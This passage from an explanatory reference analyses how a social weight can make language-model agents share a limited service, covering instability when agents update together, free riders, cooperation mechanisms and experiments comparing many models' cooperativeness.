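One remedy, stretching both sets of scores so that the worst candidate on the list gets 0 and the best gets 1, works badly with short lists. If one of two candidates is better for the agent and the other is better for the group, stretching makes both p and g equal to 1. The agent then always switches at λ = 0.5, even if it gives up a large private gain to spare the group a trivial loss. Scores on a fixed scale preserve the size of the harm, so a judge should ideally estimate something countable, such as how many of the other agents' requests will fail.

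It also helps to keep the two scores separate until the agent chooses an action. Zhang and colleagues compared learning from separate usefulness and safety scores with learning from a single blended score. They first trained both versions with equal weights, then varied the weight. The separate scores consistently did better, which is useful for an operator who expects to adjust λ later.

Instead of using a weight, the agent could take the candidate with the best private score among those whose group score reaches a set minimum, so the two scales would not have to match. Zhang and colleagues describe conditions under which such a rule is equivalent to some choice of weight, but the two can differ when the list of candidates is short. Suppose three candidates have private scores of 1, 0.4 and 0, and group scores of 0, 0.4 and 1. The agent would not choose the second candidate under any λ,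 because its total is always 0.4 and one of the others always totals at least 0.5. The agent would choose it if the minimum group score were 0.4.

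## When several agents score and choose at the same time

Each agent estimates the others' demand from what they did in earlier steps. If all the agents update their estimates from the same observations and act at the same moment, each can make a sensible choice and their total demand can still end up above or below capacity.

### How considerate agents overload a service

In the congestion game, an agent whose social weight is above the threshold asks for whatever capacity it believes the others will leave. If it estimates average demand at μ, it asks for

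x = C − (n − 1)μ

or for nothing if the result is negative. Mumcu and Yilmaz publish the rule for updating μ but don't analyse what happens when everyone follows it at once. The analysis below is this reference's own. It assumes that identical agents start with the same estimate and have full candidate lists, so they can pick any demand from 0 to 10.

1. Every agent asks for C − (n − 1)μ, so this is also the average demand in that step.
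2. Each agent then moves its estimate towards that average by a fraction α. The new estimate is (1 − α)μ + α(C − (n − 1)μ), which simplifies to (1 − αn)μ + αC.
3. The correct estimate is C/n, or 4 units in the five-agent game. Each step multiplies the distance from it by 1 − αn.

The error shrinks only if 1 − αn lies between −1 and 1, so α must be below 2/n. For five agents the limit is 0.4, and for fifty it is 0.04. The table shows total demand when five agents share 20 units and start with an estimate of 3.

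| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Step 2 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Step 4 | 22.5 | 20 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Step 5 | 21.25 | 20 | 21.25 | 41.25 |
| Overloaded steps out of 20 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Average welfare over 20 steps, β = 1.6 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 18.5 | 3.2 |

At α = 0.5, the agents alternate between all crowding into the service and all withdrawing. Their average welfare is 3.2, barely above the 2 points that five selfish agents would get, although every agent gives the group enough weight to satisfy the theorem. At α = 0.1, the group overloads the service in all 20 steps but still gets 94% of the maximum welfare, because the excess soon becomes tiny. Ranking the two groups by overload rate alone would put the α = 0.5 group first, despite its lower welfare.

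The starting estimate matters too. If the agents begin at 5 instead of 3, with α = 0.1, total demand rises from 0 to 10 to 15 and on towards 20, and the service is never overloaded. A coarse list of candidates can also help a group settle. With whole-number demands and λ = 0.9, the slow group's demand goes from 40 to 30, stays at 25 for two rounds, and then remains at exactly 20, while the fast group's keeps swinging.

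Small shared errors have large effects because each agent multiplies its estimate of average demand by n − 1, and all n agents then act on the result. If five agents all underestimate average demand by 0.1, total demand is 2 units too high. Delayed observations can also destabilise a group that would otherwise settle. If they arrive one step late, the limit on α for five agents falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

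A similar problem arises in markets where firms choose quantities. Theocharis showed in 1960 that the equilibrium is unstable with more than three firms, a result cited in *Ambiguity aversion as a route to randomness in a duopoly game* (2023). In the standard version, each firm expects its rivals to repeat their last output and cuts its own output by half a unit for each extra unit they produce. SWA's agents cut a full unit, so they overreact even more unless they update slowly.

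### What the safety margin and the centring term change

The two optional adjustments to SWA's group score are meant to add stability, but neither changes the factor 1 − αn, so neither stops the swings at α = 0.5.

With a safety margin, agents above the threshold aim for a total slightly below capacity. With a margin of 2 units and α = 0.1, total demand falls from 30 to 24, 21 and 19.5, then approaches 18. Overload ends after three steps, but a tenth of the capacity permanently goes unused. At α = 0.5, total demand still oscillates, starting with 30, 0, 45 and 0.

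The centring term, γ · (X − C)², does not change what an agent above the threshold asks for, since its best total was already at capacity. The term affects agents below the threshold, which would otherwise demand as much as they can. With SWA's scores, a capacity of 10 units, a severity of 1.6 and γ = 0.1, an agent with λ = 0.6 aims for a total of about 23.7. Centring therefore makes the switch at the threshold gradual instead of sudden.

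It also brings back the clipping problem at this severity, because predicted welfare reaches zero at a load of 31.5 instead of 53. If every agent initially expects the others to demand 8 units each, the agents get stuck demanding 10 units each.

### Do language models move in lockstep?

Groups of language-model agents sometimes come close to the extreme case of identical agents with identical estimates. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents built on GPT-5.4 mini choose repeatedly between two identical roads. The trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on the same road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When agents knew only their own recent trips, about 99% of them changed roads every round, and the average trip took 96 minutes, compared with about 61 if they had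 chosen by coin toss.

Telling the agents which road had been emptier cut the average travel time to 64 minutes. Adding a one-sentence warning that many drivers were likely to switch to that road raised the average to 95 minutes, because about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road to avoid a rush that didn't happen. Any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents built on Claude Haiku and Gemini also followed the tip less after the warning, but they didn't converge on one road.

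This result is a reason to be cautious about group scores based on simulation. An agent can choose better by predicting how the others will react, but if all the agents make the same prediction and act on it, the prediction becomes false.

Giving different agents different information worked better. In groups of 20, the average trip took 65 minutes when five agents got the warning and the rest saw the previous day's travel times, compared with 71 minutes when all saw the times and 95 when all got the tip and warning. The two subgroups' errors partly cancelled out. In SWA's rule, different starting estimates would not be enough, because the average estimate still follows the same equation as long as no agent's demand reaches its upper or lower limit.

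Other experiments also suggest that groups can do worse than chance. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had each agent in a group of three or four decide each round whether to request one unit of a limited resource. Overload occurred in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones, though the two sets of runs differed in other ways too. If each agent had made requests at random with probability C/n, overload would have occurred in 26% to 31% of rounds.

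Mixing models does not reliably prevent overload. In Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven agents ran on very small language models that predicted demand, and separate code turned each prediction into a weighted random choice about whether to make a request. Mixed models that also adapted to rewards caused less overload than identical random agents when capacity was well above half the number of agents, but more when capacity was scarce. The comparison somewhat favours the random agents because their request probability was set to match the capacity, which the other agents did not know.

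Changing the order of moves can help more than changing the agents. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested agents on the dining philosophers problem, a classic puzzle about deadlock. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat. The table shows how often groups failed, either by deadlocking or running out of time.

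| Model | All act at once | Agents take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13% | 0% |

When Claude agents took turns, they failed largely because they waited too long. When Gemini agents acted simultaneously, three rounds of messages before each move eliminated failures in 20 runs, while one round made almost no difference. Prompts that told agents to vary their timing, or gave neighbours different orders for picking up forks, also eliminated failures.

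Turn-taking would also stop the swings in SWA's game if each agent could see the current total before it moved. Suppose all five agents demand 8 units, for a total of 40, and then revise their demands one at a time. In a calculation made for this reference, the first two drop to zero and the third cuts its demand to 4, which brings the total to 20. The last two keep their 8 units because the service is no longer overloaded. The order of moves therefore determines who gets what, and the group score does not penalize the unequal split.

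### Free riders and unequal weights

Restrained agents are also open to exploitation because the group score doesn't depend on how units are distributed. An agent with λ = 0 can take 10 units and leave 2.5 to each of the other four without lowering welfare, so the group score gives those four no reason to resist.

The published update rule makes the outcome slightly worse because each restrained agent includes its own low demand in its estimate. When the estimates settle, each of these agents demands 2.86 units instead of 2.5, and the service stays overloaded by 1.4 units.

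The next table shows what happens as more owners set their agents' weight to zero. These calculations, made for this reference, assume that severity is 1.6 and that restrained agents know the others' demand and share any remaining capacity equally.

| Selfish agents | Payoff of each selfish agent | Payoff of each restrained agent | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 20 |
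| 2 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 6.8 | −3.2 | 14 |
| 4 | 3.6 | −6.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.4 | – | 2 |

An owner gains at least 6 points by switching its agent from restrained to selfish, whatever the others do. So when the agents have separate owners, choosing λ is itself a social dilemma.

People can benefit from agents' restraint in the same way, even if the agents don't intend it. In the road experiment, Ezaki and colleagues also tested groups of 15 agents and 5 humans. The humans increasingly took the road the agents avoided, and their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

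Different weights may still be reasonable when agents have different roles. Mumcu and Yilmaz suggest giving more social responsibility to high-impact agents, such as those that can write to a database, and letting read-only agents be more self-interested. They expect a boundary between stable and unstable combinations of weights, which they call a "critical surface".

In the five-agent game with identical roles, the group can stay within capacity as long as at least three of the five weights are above 0.85, because two selfish agents use at most 20 units. The boundary is stepped rather than smooth, since raising one agent's weight from 0.9 to 1 does not make up for another agent's weight being too low.

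Less intuitively, when agents differ in impact, the more harmful one can need the lower weight. Suppose the group loses 3 points for each unit of overload the writing agent causes and 1.6 for each unit a reading agent causes, with all five agents sharing the loss equally. The writer then stops gaining from overload at λ = 0.5 and a reader at λ = 0.85. The writer's threshold is lower because both it and the group lose more from each unit of overload it causes. A misjudgement by the writer also does more damage, which is a reason to give it a higher weight, but that reason doesn't come from the theorem's incentive condition.

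### Making cooperation pay for selfish agents

Another approach leaves the agents selfish and changes the rules so that cooperation is in their interest. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four kinds of rules, which they call mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and remember recent rounds, so they can punish each other.
- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but players see their new partner's history. One version also includes the history of earlier partners.
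- **Mediation.** Players may let a mediator choose for them. Its choice depends on who else has delegated, and everyone knows its plan in advance.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments to each other that depend on what they do.

Six model set-ups played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own points. For mediation and contracts, the agents first wrote proposals and voted on them. The researchers tested every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

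In the first two columns of results, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The adapted result comes from a simulation in which better-performing models gradually replaced the others. The last column shows the public goods results, converted to the same scale for this reference.

| Mechanism | Average, all four games | After adaptation | Average, public goods |
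|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | – | 0.17 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' history | 0.23 | – | 0.10 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Without a mechanism, the models almost always defected, as the prompt instructed, so this result is weak evidence of how they behave under other instructions. The adapted results are more informative. Pressure to copy successful set-ups, which spread selfish strategies in the simulation by Willis and colleagues, raised cooperation here because the new rules rewarded cooperation.

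Tewolde and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, all four mechanisms can support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, but universal defection also remains an equilibrium. This may help explain why the results differ so much. Reputation worked worst, and giving agents more history lowered cooperation. Contracts worked best, partly because one good proposal was often enough. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did.

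Contracts can also create new ways to exploit a generous agent. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point that everyone gets when nobody contributes. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player gets when all contribute. The margins of error are wide, but Tewolde and colleagues also observed that Claude was sometimes too nice under contracts.

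### Combining a mechanism with a social weight

A payment rule can replace part of the social weight. Suppose an agent in the five-agent game pays the other four a fee for every unit it demands above 4. The fee moves points between agents without changing welfare, so it enters only the private score. At a severity of 1.6, the critical weight falls as the fee rises. This result again comes from calculations made for this reference.

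| Fee per unit | Critical weight λ* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.68 | 0 |

A fee of 0.68 removes the selfish gain, so the weight is unnecessary if the owners can agree on that fee and enforce it. Using both the fee and the weight is more useful when the owners can price only part of the harm. They can write a contract that charges for requests to a service because both sides can count them, but it is much harder to write one that charges for a long message that pushes useful instructions out of a shared conversation. A group score could account for the rest of the harm. However, separate owners would still have to rely mainly on the fee, since each can set its own agent's λ to zero.

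Unlike a fee or a weight, a mediator could assign 4 units to each agent, which would settle the division and prevent the swings caused by simultaneous choices. To make selfish agents delegate, it could announce that if anyone refuses, it will demand 10 units for every agent that delegated. A refuser would then get at most 0.4 points instead of 4.

Repetition is harder to combine with a high social weight because it relies on a similar threat. Five selfish agents can sustain demands of 4 by threatening to demand 10 forever after any violation. An agent that breaks the agreement gains 4.08 points once and loses 3.6 in every later round, so the threat works if the chance of another round is at least 53%. Agents with λ = 0.9 would not carry out the threat, because SWA's rule has them cut their demand when someone else overloads the service, which rewards the violator. A fixed λ doesn't prevent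 this, but a designer could lower an agent's weight after a violation and restore it later, or train agents to resist exploitation.

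## What the experiments show, and how far the method carries across base models

The main evidence that SWA works with language models is one experiment by Mumcu and Yilmaz in the congestion game their theorem describes.

### The experiment

Five agents shared 20 units of capacity at a severity of 1.6, and each episode lasted 20 steps. The base models proposed the demands, and formulas supplied both scores. The researchers varied λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the sampling settings and the number of candidates fixed. They used five small base models: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct and one each from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families.

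The experiments measured the overload rate (the share of steps in which total demand exceeded capacity) and the change in average welfare compared with the same model at λ = 0. The welfare measure is needed because agents that demand nothing never overload the service but also gain nothing from it.

In all five models, overload was high when the weight λ was low and fell sharply near 0.85. With some models it fell gradually at intermediate weights, while with others it occurred in almost every step until λ neared 0.85. Welfare rose most over the range where overload fell, and total demand stayed near capacity, so the agents did not avoid overload just by using very little.

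Mumcu and Yilmaz then repeated the test with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct at two severities. At severity 3, where the critical weight is 0.5, overload persisted below λ = 0.5 and disappeared at or above it. At severity 1.6, overload stayed high until λ approached 0.85. Overload also reduced welfare more at the higher severity. With a limit of 10 units per agent, five agents that always demand the maximum have a total welfare of 2 at severity 1.6 and −40 at severity 3, by a calculation made for this reference.

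The severity test is the strongest part of the experiment because the theory predicts which way the switch should move and by how much. However, severity is also an input to the formula for the group score, so a script with no language model would show a similar shift if its candidates included suitable demands.

The paper gives no error bars and does not say how many episodes each result covers. If each result came from a single episode and the steps were independent, the standard error at a true overload rate of 50% would be 11 percentage points, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance. The experiment also does not include agents that were simply told to share or fine-tuned to do so, and it does not test larger models or groups that mix base models.

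### Where overload stops

The results at a severity of 1.6 are consistent with the critical weight of 0.85, but also with 0.77, the value that follows from the experiment's scores if each agent may demand up to 10 units. Only the runs at λ = 0.8 could show which value is right. Mumcu and Yilmaz describe a sharp decline as λ approaches 0.85, which is consistent with both.

The test at a severity of 3 makes the lower value more likely. Overload persisted at λ = 0.4 and ended at 0.5, so the scores probably produced a threshold between those weights. If the agents had complete lists of candidates and the group score used capacity as its reference value, the limit on demand was between 10 and 15 units. A limit in that range implies a threshold of 0.69 to 0.77 at a severity of 1.6. By this calculation, made for this reference under those assumptions, overload should already have ended at λ = 0.8,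 where the theorem still predicts overload.

Gaps in the candidate lists could have hidden this difference. Suppose each agent may demand up to 12 units and expects the others to use 16. At a severity of 1.6, it switches at 0.74 if its candidates are 4 and 12, and at 0.86 if they are 2 and 12. A group could therefore appear to match the theoretical value of 0.85 only because its models proposed an unsuitable set of demands.

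A threshold below 0.85 would also make the gradual improvement in some models easier to explain. While λ is below the threshold set by the scores, every extra unit raises an agent's total, so the agent takes its largest candidate. Raising λ within that range, for example from 0.2 to 0.4, should change none of its choices. A steady decline at intermediate weights suggests that the threshold was lower, that the experiment used the optional centring term, or that the results varied by chance.

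Even above the threshold, the outcome depends on which actions the model proposes. At λ = 0.9, with a limit of 10 units, falling one unit short of capacity lowers an agent's total by 0.055, while exceeding capacity by one unit lowers it by 0.017. An agent that cannot hit capacity exactly will therefore choose to exceed it by three units over falling short by one. Models that propose the exact fair share of 4 units will look more stable than models that don't, even if they are no more inclined to favor the group.

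### Three meanings of "model-agnostic"

Mumcu and Yilmaz call their approach "model-agnostic". The term could refer to any of three claims:

- **Attachment.** The procedure can run with any model that is able to propose actions.
- **Direction.** A higher λ makes agents more considerate whichever model they run on.
- **Calibration.** The same λ gives the same result with every model, so an operator can replace the model and keep the setting.

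The experiment supports the claim that the method can be attached to different base models, since the same procedure ran with models from five families. This is the least surprising of the claims, because the procedure only requires a list of proposed actions from the model.

The evidence that the method shifts outcomes in the intended direction is weaker than it looks. All five models produced less overload at high weights, but the selection rule guarantees much of this. If the candidate list and the scores stay the same, raising λ can never move an agent to a candidate with a lower group score. Such a candidate could win only through a higher private score, which counts for less as λ rises. The models still had to propose demands small enough for the rule to choose, but most models could probably do that in a game where each action is a number.

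The experiment provides very little evidence about calibration. Both scores were calculated arithmetically, so all five models used the same scoring method, and their results still differed at intermediate weights. Their agreement near 0.85 mostly reflects the shared formula. That agreement would be stronger evidence if each model had estimated for itself how much an action would harm the group.

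### If the base model also judges

For a task with no formula for scoring actions, such as writing in a shared conversation, a language model has to supply the scores. The model's tendency to favor others can then affect the result. The model may never propose the greedy action, which would reduce overload even at λ = 0. It may overestimate or underestimate the harm to the group. It may also give a greedy action too low a private score.

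The last of these effects is easy to calculate in the congestion game. Suppose the model's private score is the agent's own payoff plus r₀ times the sum of the others' payoffs. SWA then adds its group score on top:

1. The agent's own payoff has a total weight of (1 − λ) + λ/n.
2. Each other agent's payoff has a total weight of (1 − λ)r₀ + λ/n.
3. The agent stops gaining from overload when the second weight divided by the first equals r*, the critical altruism coefficient. This happens at

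λ/(1 − λ) = n(r* − r₀)/(1 − r*)

If r₀ is already at least r*, the agent needs no social weight. The table, calculated for this reference, applies the formula to five agents.

| Weight on others already in the private score (r₀) | λ needed, severity 1.6 | λ needed, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

A negative r₀ describes a model that treats others' losses as a gain. As r₀ rises, the required λ changes slowly at first and then very quickly. At a severity of 1.6, it falls by 0.1 as r₀ goes from 0 to 0.25, and by another 0.5 as r₀ goes from 0.25 to 0.5. Small errors in measuring r₀ for a considerate model can therefore lead to large errors in λ.

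In the congestion game, an operator could avoid this problem by setting λ high for every model. A high λ is riskier in games where too much altruism can trap agents in a bad equilibrium. In the earlier example of two agents choosing among four machines, agents could get stuck once the altruism coefficient r reached 0.75. At λ = 0.7, a model with r₀ = 0 would stay below that threshold, with an overall r of 0.54, but a model with r₀ = 0.5 would exceed it, with an overall r of 0.77.

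### How much base models differ

Base models differ widely in how often they cooperate. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in two-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. They gave the agents no explicit goal. In some runs the game's description was neutral, and in others it gave cooperation a moral meaning, such as protecting users' privacy, using a safer production process or honouring a contract. Each agent played against an opponent that always cooperated and one that always defected, and in half the set-ups a low payoff could end the game early.

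The table shows average cooperation, which in the public goods game means the share of its money that an agent contributed.

| Model | Neutral description | Moral description | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 48.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 28.8 |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 26.8 |
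| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 7.9 |

The moral descriptions raised cooperation in every model, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini started almost level and ended 20 points apart. An intervention can thus shift every model in the same direction but with different strength. These results are for moral descriptions rather than a social weight, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how newer models would respond to λ.

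Cooperation is also an imperfect measure of concern for others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, changed its behaviour strongly when opponents always defected, so its average cooperation partly reflects retaliation. All nine models cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. Backmann and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the public goods game allows partial contributions.

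Willis and colleagues specified the attitude, collective or selfish, and still found differences between models. Each of their three models wrote 512 strategies for each combination of game and attitude, and the researchers ran each strategy against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a four-player game of seven rounds. The table shows how often the strategies cooperated.

| Model | Attitude | Public goods | Collective risk | Common resource |
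|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

In the collective-risk game, the group avoids a loss if at least half of its members contribute. In the common-resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows. Gemini's collective strategies cooperated least in all three games. In the public goods game, they typically cooperated only if all three opponents had cooperated in the previous round, while the other two models' strategies typically required only one to have done so.

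More cooperation did not always mean more welfare. When Willis and colleagues played each model's strategies against each other, Gemini did best in the public goods game, and its groups achieved good welfare even when every strategy was selfish. But in the common-resource game, groups of 64 using only Gemini's collective strategies reached just half of the possible welfare range, while the other two models did well. In the collective-risk game, all three models' collective strategies contributed more than necessary. An operator who ranked the models by cooperation in one game could therefore choose the wrong λ for another.

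A model's behaviour can also depend on details unrelated to the payoffs. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost 100% of the time regardless of history length. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time with no history and 25% with a history length of 80. In one dilemma, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate rose from 0.7% at a length of 2 to 99.3% at 3, then fell to 0% at 5. A weight chosen during short trials might not suit a model this sensitive to history length later in a long task.

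Switching between versions of a model may also affect the results. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) tested several models in the same environment and found that altered variants of a model produced different levels of cooperation from the original. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that some modern models responded consistently across games and prompts when they learned how closely another agent's decisions resembled their own, but the responses differed drastically between models.

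### Concern for others or poor decisions?

These differences in behaviour do not show that the models value others' payoffs differently. A model may also cooperate because it expects a reward later, or defect because it fails to look ahead. This matters for SWA because its rule replaces the model's final choice but keeps its scores, so it would remove errors in choosing but preserve any concern for others in the scores.

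Yao and colleagues tried to measure the concern directly by inferring θ, the weight on the other agent's payoff, from the quantities that two Gemini agents produced in a market game. Both agents started at θ = 0 and reached 1 by the fifth round. In a later test, one agent's θ returned to 1 after the other had overproduced and then cut its output.

These estimates come from one model, so they show how much the weight can vary within a model, not how models differ. The method also exaggerates the variation. One agent produced 3.75 units in each of the third, fourth and fifth rounds, yet its estimated θ rose from 0.5 to 0.875 to 1 because the other agent produced less.

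Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, separate the two explanations more carefully. One set of parameters in their statistical model describes how much an agent values its own payoff, the partner's payoff, equality and the environment. Another set describes how the agent decides, including how far it plans ahead, how much it discounts the future, how consistently it picks the better action, and how often it repeats its last move or acts at random. They estimate both sets together from the agent's choices.

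The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three social dilemmas of one to five rounds. Each agent played with a scripted partner whose rule it knew, which removed most of the uncertainty about what the partner would do. They also gave the models 15 sets of separate choices, such as how to divide money between themselves and someone else.

Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave the partner's payoff about the same weight as their own in the separate choices, but almost no weight in the games. With two players, these results correspond to λ = 1 and λ = 0 on SWA's scale, by a conversion made for this reference. The gap persisted in the final round, so poor planning over several rounds cannot explain all of it.

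This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to set λ by asking a model about its preferences. In the five-agent congestion game, the model would need no extra weight on the group if its private scores resembled its separate choices, but the full 0.85 at a severity of 1.6 if they resembled its play. Rating one candidate at a time seems closer to the separate choices, but nobody has tested which pattern a judge's scores follow.

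The results also cast some doubt on the idea that each base model has its own fixed level of altruism. All three models gave the partner almost the same low weight in all three games, although their choices differed. Tewolde and colleagues likewise found that agents almost always defected in the unmodified dilemmas, whichever model they used, though the agents had been told to maximise their own points. Much of the variation in other experiments may therefore come from what models expect of others, how far ahead they plan and how they interpret the prompt.

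Abels and colleagues found that parameters fitted in one game helped predict choices in another. In most comparisons, these parameters predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as a model of an agent that acted perfectly on its instructions. The collective-risk game gave the best predictions for all three models. An operator might therefore learn more about a model from a short trial game than from a questionnaire. But the study covers only short games with known partners and one wording for each game. The researchers also caution that their method cannot separate values from decision errors with certainty.

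### A test that would settle the question

A test of calibration would have to vary the model that proposes actions independently of the model that scores them. For example, each of five base models could propose candidates, and all five models and SWA's formula could score each set. A random number generator could serve as a sixth proposer, to show how much of the result requires a language model.

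The congestion game is a good starting point because the correct scores are known. The researchers should choose settings where the competing explanations predict different results. With a limit of 20 units per agent and a severity of 1.6, SWA's scores imply a switch at λ = 0.63, while the theorem gives 0.85. Steps of 0.02 in λ would separate these clearly, as long as the scores were not clipped and every list included the fair share.

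Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in overload rate between two models would also take about 140 episodes per combination. This assumes that overload rates vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and it uses the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

For each combination, the researchers would record the lowest λ at which overload stayed below, say, 10% of steps. They could call the setting transferable if that value differed by no more than 0.05 across models. If it differed by more, they could estimate each model's r₀ in a separate game and check whether the formula above predicted the required λ, ideally for models not used to develop the procedure. If the prediction succeeded, operators could adjust λ after a short trial with each new model; otherwise, they would have to tune it for every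 combination of model and task.

The same design should then be repeated in a task that has no formula, such as editing a shared code base, with both short and long histories. If the required weight λ depended mainly on the judge, an operator could keep one judge for the whole group and replace the agents' base models without choosing a new λ each time.

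## Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

An operator who wants more considerate agents could also prompt them to be considerate or fine-tune the base model for it. Mumcu and Yilmaz did not test SWA against either method. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same games but did not include scoring candidate actions. Any comparison of all three has to draw on studies with different models and tasks, so it can show each method's strengths and weaknesses but not rank them.

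### A weight stated in words

An operator can easily ask a model to be considerate, but also needs it to be considerate to the right degree. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested how eight language models respond to a specific request. They used social value orientation, a psychological measure of how much people care about others' outcomes relative to their own. The measure is an angle calculated from six choices about dividing points with another person. Angles between about −12° and 22° count as individualistic, and angles between 22° and 57° as prosocial.

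The prompt listed the six choices that a real person had made, gave the resulting angle and told the model to act accordingly. A second version of the prompt asked the model to predict what that person would do. With 56 such profiles, the models played the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass. A player who stops takes 75% of the pot and leaves the rest to the other player. Each pass adds 40 points to the pot. If both players pass until the end, they get nothing in one version of the game and half the pot each in the other.

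The profiles brought the models' stopping rates closer to those of human players, reducing the error from default play by an average of 25% in the first version of the game and 36% in the second. More prosocial profiles generally led to less stopping. In the first version, however, a coin toss at every turn would have matched the human players better than all but two of the models.

How closely behaviour follows the requested value matters more for steering. At the last decision in the second version, a player can stop, taking 180 points and leaving the other player 60, or pass, which gives both players 140. A player that gives the other's points a fixed weight r compares 180 + 60r with 140 + 140r, so it should pass if r is above 0.5. The table applies this rule to two of the most common angles in the human sample. The last column comes from the curve that Saponara and colleagues fitted to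 all eight models, and the other columns were calculated for this report.

| Requested angle | Fixed weights r that lead to this angle | Stops if it applies the weight exactly | Models' rate of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8° | 0 to 0.36 | Always | 54% |
| 37° | 0.5 to 0.92 | Never | 33% |

The request moved behaviour in the right direction, but only by 21 percentage points, whereas an exact rule would have switched it completely. The study's design may explain some of this imprecision. The study aimed to reproduce human behaviour, which is itself inconsistent, and an average over eight models can hide a sharp switch in one of them. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning, so the models could not work out the payoffs before answering.

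The profile also leaves the weight unclear. In the five-agent congestion game at a severity of 3, an agent stops gaining from overload at r = 0.17. Weights of 0.1 and 0.3 both lead to an angle of 8°, so the same profile fits an agent that would overload the service and one that would hold back. An operator could state r in the prompt, but the model would still have to estimate the payoffs, weight them and compare the totals at every step. SWA's software does the weighting and comparison exactly, but the result still depends on the quality of the scores.

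Prompts that describe a rule or a character have similar problems. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o either that it was purely self-interested or that it balanced self-interest with what would happen if everyone acted the same way. With both prompts, the model cooperated at a high rate that varied little with the payoffs. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues told a small Qwen model to play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. The model behaved roughly as instructed in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the same approach did not produce robust cooperation in two games about dividing items, where the model first had to work out from the items' values which division was cooperative.

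### How training changes cooperation

Training can change how agents treat each other even when nobody intends it to. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a model from each of seven families: the pretrained model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played social dilemmas for 200 rounds and could see either the last two or the last forty rounds.

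In the six two-action games, the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after the further training. With the longer history, both trained versions cooperated less than the pretrained models in each game, averaged across the families.

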